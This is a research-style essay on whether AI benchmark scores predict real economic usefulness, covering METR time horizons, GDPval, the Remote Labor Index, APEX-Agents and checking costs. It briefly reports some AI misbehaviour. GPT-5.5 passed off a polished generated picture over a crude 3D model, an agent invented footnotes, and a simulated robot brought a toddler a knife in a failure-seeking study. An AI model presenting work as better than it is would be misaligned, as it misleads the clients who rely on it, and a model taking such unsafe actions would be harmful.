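| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 3 hours |

The step from GPT-4 to o1 is almost twice as large as the step from o1 to GPT-5 when measured in units of capability, but less than a third as large when measured in minutes of time horizon. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, which converts to a time horizon that doubles about every four months.

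METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve that let this amount vary, and it predicted success better on tasks left out of the fitting. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

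Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured time horizons have grown exponentially. But METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and the relationship may not hold for tasks that take a month or a year. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded collection of tasks as nearly saturated. METR stopped adding models to the chart after Claude Mythos in May 2026.

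### Does capability have a natural unit?

The 2026 essay that compared maths scores of six and four out of ten argues that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which one unit is always the same amount of improvement. Two links connect a test score to what people care about. The first runs from the score to the trait that the test measures, such as a tendency to answer maths questions correctly, and the second runs from that trait to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Scores can still rank models correctly when these links are loose, but the size of the gap between two scores is meaningful only if both links are almost as tight as a law of physics. A stopwatch measures a footballer's sprint exactly, and faster players are better on average, but nobody would say that a player who runs 10% faster is 10% better at football.

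The time horizon gives strange results if taken literally as a measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so that single update added more minutes than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The essay suggests that the exponential comes from people rather than from AI. The time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder, so steady progress in AI would look exponential when measured in human time. One can reply that employers pay for labour by the hour, so minutes are a reasonable unit for economic purposes. The essay partly accepts this, but a model that can complete eight-hour tasks cannot necessarily do a day's work, as a later section explains.

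The essay suggests that an apparent acceleration in progress may partly reflect a change in the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that the growth of frontier capability nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which the newest models are especially good. The ECI can distinguish better models from changed benchmarks only by assuming that every benchmark has the same shape of curve. METR's time horizons sped up at about the same time, but this may not be independent confirmation, because models were then moving from the very short tasks in METR's collection to the longer ones.

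The essay's author calls this explanation far from conclusive. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out later in 2024 and could well have caused a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues' method is not reliable enough to settle the question alone, because it found an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulated histories that contained none. The essay's author also concedes that the exact choice of curve makes little difference to the ECI's long-run picture.

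The essay concludes that economic measures are probably the least bad, because what people pay for a better model at least shows how much they value the improvement. Epoch AI hopes that a point on its index might translate into revenue. That would in effect address the essay's pessimism, because a capability point with a reasonably stable price would not need a natural size.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) come close to estimating such a price in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing one line of text, and measured each model's capability with their own combination of benchmarks. Among models that were otherwise comparable, including in price, an extra standard deviation of capability multiplied a model's share of usage by about fifteen, so scores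 evidently carry information that buyers act on. Using the ECI instead changed the estimate by no more than 11%.

The value of a capability gain varies widely between tasks, though. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that the same gain multiplies a model's share by about 20 in programming but only 1.6 in trivia, where the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The value also depends on the competition. A typical frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, even though its abilities hadn't changed. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of what it lost.

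Market share is therefore a poor measure of output. If every model on the marketplace improved by one standard deviation, all the shares would stay the same under Zhang and colleagues' equations, even if people could then do much more useful work. The buyers are also unusual because they can switch easily, and the data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts.

### How designers choose the questions

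Even a perfect scale would measure only what the questions test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers can't measure a model's capability directly, as they can a person's height, so they have to infer it from performance on tasks. A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. Scores on different benchmarks for mathematical reasoning, for example, should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of something else. Researchers have applied the same idea to benchmarks made from paid work, which the next section covers.

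*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though it could be enough for a paper to suggest that its design captured users' intentions better. Just 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, the comparison that matters most for predicting economic effects. The review stops in 2024 and depends on judgements on which its experts agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

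Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. This matters for small benchmarks, where a ten-point gain may be luck. On a test with 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of five points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about seven points if the results are independent, so a ten-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors.

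Benchmarks differ from work partly because of cost. A test with a thousand questions is cheap to run if a computer can grade it, and 81.3% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Much of what people are paid for, such as advising a client or planning a project, has no single correct answer to store. Reusing existing exams is also cheap, but the benchmark then has the same quirks as the exam. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model that scores well on it may not do as well on problems with awkward numbers.

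Designers of early language benchmarks also had little reason to imitate paid work, because they did not expect models to do any. They wanted cheap puzzles that would show whether one method was better than another. Greg Burnham recalls on Epoch AI's podcast that around 2019 it was unclear whether benchmark scores correlated with anything. The tests were not meant to predict economic value, and most of them predicted it poorly.

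Developers have a reason to train their models for a benchmark once it becomes well known. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks on which a major developer had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate and could easily arise by chance. Because the test included only 19 benchmarks, it is better evidence against very large distortions than against moderate ones.

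Training a model on thousands of spreadsheet problems may make it better at both a spreadsheet benchmark and real spreadsheets, so this kind of training isn't necessarily cheating. But the improvement might not extend to other work, which makes forecasting harder. Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, and Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. Models may have a general ability that raises all the scores, or companies may collect training data for many subjects at once. Under the first explanation, a higher score is a reason to expect progress on work that nobody has tested, but under the second it is weak evidence about work for which nobody has collected data.

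Designers also look for tasks that current models fail, so that a new test doesn't saturate at once. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes the tasks in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, as "optimized to be hard for models". Selecting tasks this way can exaggerate the speed of progress. Suppose the best model can do 700 of the 1,000 tasks in some field, and a designer builds a benchmark from the 300 it fails, so that it scores zero. If the next model can do 850 of the 1,000 tasks, including all of the original 700, it scores 50% on the benchmark, even though the share of the field's tasks that models can do has risen by only fifteen points.

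These choices help explain why even specialists have misread what a score would mean for the economy. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, says that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer questions like those in GPQA to have much larger economic effects than he had seen by the time models scored about 50%. He suspects the problem will persist, because long, complicated work may be inherently hard to turn into a gradable test. Burnham thinks people expected too much of GPQA. A high score showed that a model could answer self-contained, graduate-level science questions, but the benchmark never measured how much those answers would help a working scientist.

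## Do benchmarks built from paid work predict better?

A test of academic questions is weak evidence about paid work, so several organisations have built benchmarks from the work itself. Three of the best known are GDPval, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) and APEX-Agents. Each gives an AI files to work from and asks for a result that a client or manager might want, such as a price quote, a legal answer or a 3D model. In February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on RLI, so at most one of them could be the share of paid work that AI can do.

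### Three tests of paid work

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover a wide range of office work. The team started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within them, it picked 44 occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. In one, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote for a prospective client, using a price list and international health standards that it must find online.

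Experts in the same occupation see the request and two or more unlabelled results, one of them by a human professional, and rank the results. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the graders judge its work to be as good as the professional's or better. The graders spent more than an hour on each comparison, and two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and the reported scores come from those 220.

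The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects, most of which clients had already paid for. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and cost $633 on average. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the product's features, based on photographs. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it.

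Human graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They left out projects that involve physical labour, contact with the client, or results that take time to appear, such as a better search ranking for a website. Projects also had to produce results that graders could inspect in a web browser, which skewed the selection towards design, video and audio.

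*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from Mercor, a company that runs a marketplace for expert workers. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out client projects, with emails, spreadsheets and slide decks. This produced 33 simulated projects with an average of 166 files each. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that require those files, and estimated that the tasks take 1.8 hours on average. One task is to find a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts.

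An AI judge grades each answer against about four criteria, and a model passes a task only if its answer meets all of them. The judge's decisions matched those of human experts on 98.5% of the criteria in a test sample. This high agreement is plausible because most criteria concern specific facts or numbers.

### How the scores have moved

When the RLI came out in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. By February 2026, the record was still only 4.2%. In July, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

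The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5 that month. That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testing conditions also improved. The first agents had an hour and $30 per project. By July, the agents had up to 24 hours, more professional software and a second AI that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. Their budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. If every Fable 5 attempt had used the full budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than clients paid a human on average. Many attempts stayed under the limit, so the real cost was lower, but a higher automation rate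 does not necessarily mean cheaper work.

GDPval scores rose faster. GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched or beat the professionals in 13.7% of comparisons, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 47.6% in Patwardhan and colleagues' original study. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

For newer models, the independent tester Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares models with one another. The models receive Elo ratings, as chess players do, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads the latest version with 1866. Fable 5 had a rating of 1932 in June, but on an earlier version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Neither rating extends the series that ended at 74%, because these tests don't compare models with human professionals.

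Work benchmarks can also rank the same two models differently. In September, Artificial Analysis rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the company's GPT-5.6 Sol on the GDPval tasks. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would lose about 56% of comparisons between the two. But Astra scored higher on tests of business workflows (69% against 60%) and reasoning about professional documents (31% against 27%). Astra took about half as many steps as Sol on the GDPval tasks, which may explain its lower rating.

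On APEX-Agents, the top score rose from 24% in January 2026 to 30% in February. Later results are hard to add to the series. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which uses the benchmark to compare ways of giving models access to software, says that its scores are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard. The leaderboard uses a newer version of the software and lets models reason for as long as possible.

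### Why one model scored 71% and 2.5%

The February scores belong to different models, but GPT-5.2 took all three tests and its results are just as far apart.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 1.8 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical result | Document or spreadsheet | Short written answer | Design, video, audio or 3D model |
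| Grader | Human expert | AI judge | Human evaluators |
| Standard | As good as a professional's work | Meets every criterion | As good as the freelancer's work and acceptable to a client |
| GPT-5.2's score | 71% | 23% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.2 had different reasoning settings in the three tests, which could explain some of the gap but hardly a factor of nearly thirty.

Task length does not explain the low RLI scores well, although Epoch AI gives it as one reason for them. GPT-5.2 did much better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour ones, and the Center for AI Safety found that success within the RLI did not fall as projects got longer. Models still fail at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks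 are harder for AI, which may hold for software but does not hold for this mix of freelance work.

The kind of output matters more. Models are generally weaker with images, video and 3D objects than with text, which makes up most of GDPval and APEX-Agents. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that among the failed projects it analysed, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt files. The successes included sound effects, logos and written reports. The tools may have caused some failures. Epoch AI points out that programs such as Photoshop do not run on the Linux computers the agents used, so the agents had to use less capable substitutes.

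The tests also differ in how much help the model gets. A GDPval task comes with all the information the model needs and little else, and scores fell when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context. In APEX-Agents, the model has to find the right files among many irrelevant ones. Its designers also favoured tasks that were hard for models, which lowers the scores for reasons unrelated to the economy.

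The rule for passing can change a score just as much. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 met 39% of the criteria on average but passed only 23% of the tasks, because missing one criterion means failing the task. With eight attempts at each task, it passed 40% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time. A firm that checks every answer might care about the 40%, while one that wants to use the model's work unchecked would care more about the 11%.

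None of the scores accounts for how much the economy spends on each kind of task. Mazeika and colleagues come closest with their measure "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the total cost of completing all the RLI projects when each goes to the cheapest human or AI that can do it. Suppose nine projects cost $200 each and a tenth costs $4,500, and AI can do two of the $200 projects for $50 each. The automation rate is 20%, but the total cost falls only from $6,300 to $6,000, or about 5%.

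### From a score to hours saved

In its February 2026 review of the three benchmarks, Epoch AI expects progress on them to accompany real usefulness, but it does not expect even near-perfect scores to mean that AI can do whole jobs. The tasks are separate pieces of work with complete instructions, and the model never has to ask the client a question or respond to feedback. If models mastered these tasks, professionals would spend less time doing them and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do with coding agents.

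Mercor's own survey gives an idea of what the tests leave out. The 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers surveyed spent 47% of their time on the core activities that informed the APEX-Agents tasks. They spent the rest on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time.

Epoch AI's expectation is a judgement based on reading the tasks, and the review does not test it against data on usefulness. But a simple calculation shows how a score could turn into saved time. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who asks a model to do a task, checks the result and does the work personally if it isn't good enough. With one attempt, the expected time is:

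expected hours = r + (1 − p)T

Here T is the time the task takes a professional without AI, r is the time needed to ask for and check the AI's result, and p is the chance that the result is good enough. The professional saves time only if p is greater than r/T.

For a seven-hour task that takes one hour to check, a model breaks even at about 14%, so GPT-4o, at 13.7%, would save no time. The expected time falls to 4.7 hours at 47.6% and to 2.8 hours at 74%. Above the break-even point, each extra ten percentage points saves another 0.7 hours.

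If a 29-hour RLI project takes an hour to check, an AI has to score above about 3.5% before using it saves time. February's record score of 4.2% would have saved only about 12 minutes per project, while Fable 5's 15.8% would save more than three and a half hours. The time saved rose about seventeenfold while the score rose about fourfold, so a forecaster who assumed that the two rise in proportion would have missed most of the change.

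This calculation assumes that a result is either usable or worthless, that the professional can tell which within an hour, and that an undetected mistake does no harm. The graders could compare results with a professional's finished work, which someone delegating a real task does not have. The Center for AI Safety describes a case in which GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, although its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work.

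Epoch AI's later article *How close is AI to taking my job* is more sceptical. It argues that GDPval might have seemed the best leading indicator of job automation, but models matched the human experts soon after its release while the economic effects of AI remained muted. This is a strong reason not to treat matching experts on GDPval as a threshold for economic change, but weaker evidence that the scores are uninformative, because firms had had only a few months to react.

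### How much of the labour market the tests cover

Even when benchmark tasks are realistic, scores on them are evidence mainly about similar work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 AI agent benchmarks with the US labour market. They used a language model to match more than 10,000 benchmark tasks to O\*NET, a government database of the tasks and skills involved in 1,016 occupations. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of the matches they checked.

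The benchmarks matched the distribution of jobs poorly. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, counts 8,622 benchmark examples for computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 5.2 million people, and 3,186 for office and administrative work, which employs 18.2 million. Computing and mathematics thus had more than nine times as many examples per worker.

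Sources differ on the size of the imbalance. Wang and colleagues put computing and mathematics at 7.6% of US employment, while Wan and colleagues cite the same study for 3.5%. The count of 5.2 million workers is closer to the lower figure, but the field is heavily overrepresented by either figure.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, yet these fields supplied 1.4% and 0.3% of the examples, so a shortage of computer-based work does not explain the imbalance. They suggest that designers favour work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to check. Designers show the same preference in the skills they test. Many benchmarks test finding information and using a computer, but few test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

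GDPval had the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks, at 47.8% of the occupational categories, equivalent to 11 of O\*NET's 23 broad job families. A benchmark can apparently cover a family with a single matching task, so this percentage does not measure how much of the labour market GDPval covers. Its 44 occupations are less than 5% of all US occupations.

Narrow coverage would matter less if progress in one field reliably carried over to others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better software skills could speed up work in many occupations, because software is so widely used. But they found that agents' success rates fell sharply on more complex tasks, even in software engineering, where designers had concentrated their efforts.

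### EconEvals and the gap between potential and use

Wan and colleagues designed EconEvals, a set of tests, to cover the whole labour market. They matched about 4.5 million real conversations between people and chatbots to the work activities in O\*NET. Only 143 of the 2,087 activities had enough real requests, so they had a language model play a worker and write requests for the rest. An AI judge then compared each model's answers with those of a reference model.

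Wan and colleagues checked whether these cheap tests could stand in for GDPval by comparing the two for 43 occupations. The two rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.67. In a list of ten models, that would put a typical model a little over two places away from its GDPval position. EconEvals matched or beat generic capability benchmarks in most comparisons, though not all the differences were statistically significant. Its questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's by the researchers' estimate.

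EconEvals's low price has drawbacks. It tests chatbot answers, whereas GDPval asks for finished work and lets models use tools. On the EconEvals tests based on real requests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came first in 35 of the 37 activities with a clear winner. On APEX-Agents, it passed 4.7% of tasks, the second-lowest score of eight models. Its rivals there were newer, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the model that best answers questions about work may still be far from able to do it.

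AI judges are also more reliable at ranking models than at scoring them. The Center for AI Safety calibrated an AI judge on older models and tried it on the RLI. It ranked the models almost as human graders did, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, when human graders had accepted only 6.3% of the model's projects. Judging the work properly required opening files in professional software, which the AI judge was bad at for the same reasons as the AI workers.

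Wan and colleagues estimate that in 47% of occupations, chatbots could cut the time needed for at least half of the tasks by a quarter or more. Their estimate comes from a simulation in which a language model plays a worker, breaks each task into steps and estimates how long each step takes with and without AI. An older method, in which a language model rates each task against a fixed list of AI capabilities, gives a figure of 68.7%.

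For example, the older method predicted that AI could save 80–100% of the time restaurant hosts spend taking reservations. The simulation estimated 0–25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the restaurant's systems can't update the waiting list or call customers. The researchers identify physical work as the most common limit on time savings, followed by privacy rules and access to companies' own systems. Live conversation and real-time monitoring also limit the savings.

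The same researchers found that 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings see little use of Claude. That figure depends on their cut-off for little use, which is 0.0025% of Claude's work-related traffic. If people spread their use evenly over O\*NET's 18,796 tasks, each would get about 0.0053%, so a task with almost half of an equal share could fall below the cut-off. Workers may also use other companies' models. The finding is good evidence that use is concentrated on relatively few tasks, but it does not show that workers do that 79% without AI. Nobody has measured the savings themselves, because language models played the workers.

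### One general ability or several?

Work benchmarks would be especially valuable to forecasters if they measured something that academic tests miss. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for such a difference in Artificial Analysis's July 2026 leaderboard. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Zhu classed four of the benchmarks as economic: two tests of multi-step tool use, one test of command-line tasks, and GDPval. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results are based on those.

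Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Models that did well on academic questions mostly did well on the work tasks too.

A model's release date alone explained about half of the variation in the general factor. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will look closely related when a comparison includes models released months apart. That relationship is less useful to a buyer choosing between models released at the same time.

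Zhu also tested how well the remaining eleven benchmarks predict a model's score on an economic one. Their simple average explained 77% of the variation. Replacing the average with three factors raised this to 81%, and on three of the four economic benchmarks the improvement was larger than chance would easily explain. So the scores contain some useful information that a single index misses. But the three factors also improved predictions of the academic benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the extra information is not specific to paid work. The improvement disappeared with a different family of statistical methods, although those fitted the data less well.

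For ranking models, then, a test such as GDPval adds only modestly to a general index. This is compatible with the huge gap between GDPval and RLI scores, because correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If three models score 50%, 60% and 70% on one test and 1%, 2% and 3% on another, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. But only a work test can show how often a model's results would satisfy a client.

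Zhu only uses test scores to predict other test scores. The data contain no wages, sales, hours or output, and Zhu lists external economic impact as outside the study's scope. The correlation between EconEvals and GDPval is also only between benchmarks, which can predict each other very well without predicting anything about the economy.

Data on real outcomes exist for Upwork, the market that supplied most of the RLI's projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. The RLI could not have predicted those changes by itself, because it measures how well AI completes a fixed set of past projects, and clients can change what they ask for.

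## Why can a model pass the test and still not do the job?

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do three tasks from his own job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and counted a task as done only if he would use the result. None of the attempts succeeded. He also forecast when AI would be able to do each task.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Forecast chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance of success by |
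|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model | Working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about survey results | Readable, but with too many errors to be worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The economic model has more than forty parameters, and Ho guessed that rebuilding its website would take a person several days. Publishing an article usually takes him two hours, most of it tedious copying and formatting. He finds writing an article easier than rebuilding the website, but he expects AI to take longer to master article writing.

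Newer models do better at Epoch's work, but Hong's November trial showed that they still don't do it well enough to replace its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a wider set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

Ho's forecast for the website relied partly on METR's time horizons, which he expected to reach about one day by the end of 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they had reached about a working week by November. That is a reason to expect the website sooner than Ho did, though an average over many tasks doesn't show whether his forecasts were right. The longer time horizons have less bearing on the article, for which he found no clear trend to extrapolate.

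### Differences between kinds of work

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still wrote their own emails. Epoch AI argued in response that time horizons vary greatly between kinds of task, and that METR had measured mostly software. A similar analysis of chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, although this relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to time.

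Using a computer through its screen was much harder for AI than writing code. OSWorld is a benchmark of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, while the best AI of spring 2025 completed a little over 40%. According to Ho, METR's time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. A model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 3 to 7.5 minutes on such tasks. This helps explain how one AI could build a working website while another failed to copy footnotes.

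AI has since become better at using computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a later version of the test, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

A model can respond well to a written description of a situation and still fail when it has to act in that situation. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about the scenarios, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they had to steer a simulated robot. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

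### Reliability

Many jobs involve long sequences of steps in which one mistake can spoil the result. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the job 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job 82% of the time, and it needs about 99.7% per step to reach 95%. Improving from 95% to 99% per step would raise its score on a benchmark of single steps by only four points, but would more than double the share of jobs it completes.

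This arithmetic assumes that the model never notices its own mistakes. A model that makes an error on 5% of steps but catches and fixes four out of five of those errors is effectively 99% reliable on each step. Learning to check its work can therefore help a model as much as learning to make fewer errors.

Time horizons also shrink quickly as the required reliability rises. For the best model in the 2025 paper, the horizon fell from an hour at a 50% success rate to about 15 minutes at 80%. It shrank by the same factor of four as the odds of success grew, from 1:1 to 4:1. If that pattern held up to 99%, where the odds are 99:1, the horizon would be about 36 seconds.

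METR has too little data at such high success rates for that figure to be reliable. People also fail at long tasks. METR's human testers completed only about half of the tasks that take an hour, though some lacked the right expertise and the pay encouraged testers to give up early.

How reliable a worker has to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Ho could delete a bad draft, but while ChatGPT's agent was working on his article, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers, in a newsletter he couldn't recall.

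### Bundled tasks and unwritten context

Benchmarks present tasks one at a time, while a worker usually does many related tasks and uses what they learned from one in the next. An AI that can do each step of a job separately may still fail at the whole job, because each step depends on what happened before it, and because it is hard to tell which of thousands of steps caused a bad result. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with the deliberately absurd argument that an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy, since any task can be split into one-second steps.

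Automating one part of a job can also leave a person with the part that is harder to automate. Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. Even if Claude wrote better questions than they do, the interviewer would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-ups. Ho warns that people tend to expect automation too early when they reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI will master it.

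Even a short task like answering an email can depend on information that nobody has written down. A reply to a job offer depends on whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. A reply about a project may depend on what two people agreed over lunch. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but giving it access to every conversation would require constant recording, which would create privacy and security problems. Lack of access to company systems was also one of the obstacles in the EconEvals simulation.

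Professional standards can be part of this unwritten context too. METR (2026) studied AI-written fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The benchmark's automatic grader runs tests to see whether each fix works. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes for three of the projects, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written the code.

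The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' own inconsistency by showing them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, so METR scored a model with a 34% approval rate at 50%, or half the human rate.

Some of the rejected code didn't solve the problem or broke something else, while some worked but was too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections, but someone who knew the project's standards would have had to write them.

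The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. A later benchmark by the AI company Cognition also tests whether a maintainer would accept the code. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model on the benchmark's hardest subset, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. Code from newer models can evidently still fall short of maintainers' standards, though a score on the hardest tasks doesn't show how often maintainers would reject ordinary AI-written code.

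SWE-bench Verified scores also became a less reliable guide to real software work because they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting them for this reason.

### The cost of checking

An employer who can't trust a model's work has to pay someone to check it. Ho gave Claude about forty comments on its article over two rounds of feedback. He still concluded that he would rather write the article from scratch, so reviewing Claude's work saved him no time.

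Checking becomes a larger share of the work as AI gets faster. If reviewing a result takes a quarter of the time needed to do the work, a person who reviews everything can work at most four times as fast. This limit holds even if the AI is free, instantaneous and always right. To exceed it, the person would have to check faster or trust the AI enough to leave some of its work unchecked.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck at that company. By August 2026, AI agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many instead built tools to monitor the agents.

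The company still produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. So checking limits the gain from AI but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Anthropic makes the agents and has reorganised its work around them, so other companies may find checking harder.

### Price

An AI that can do a task reliably may still cost more than a person. This problem is greatest for physical work, according to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study of how well current robots can do the tasks in US jobs. Robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks, which take up 34% of all working hours, but they are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks.

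Many robots also need a controlled setting, such as an assembly line built around them. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, gives welding as an example of the cost. A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished work. Automating those tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Packing is one of the exceptions, since robots can do 97% of the work and compete on cost.

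Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. If that continues, it will take 40 years for robots to become cheaper than people for 10% of job tasks, and they would then cost about 30% of what they do now. At that rate, welding robots would take more than 50 years to become as cheap as welders, if wages stayed the same. This could happen sooner if manufacturers found a much cheaper way to build robots, but even if prices fell by another 20%, robots would compete on cost only for physical tasks that make up 0.8% of working hours.

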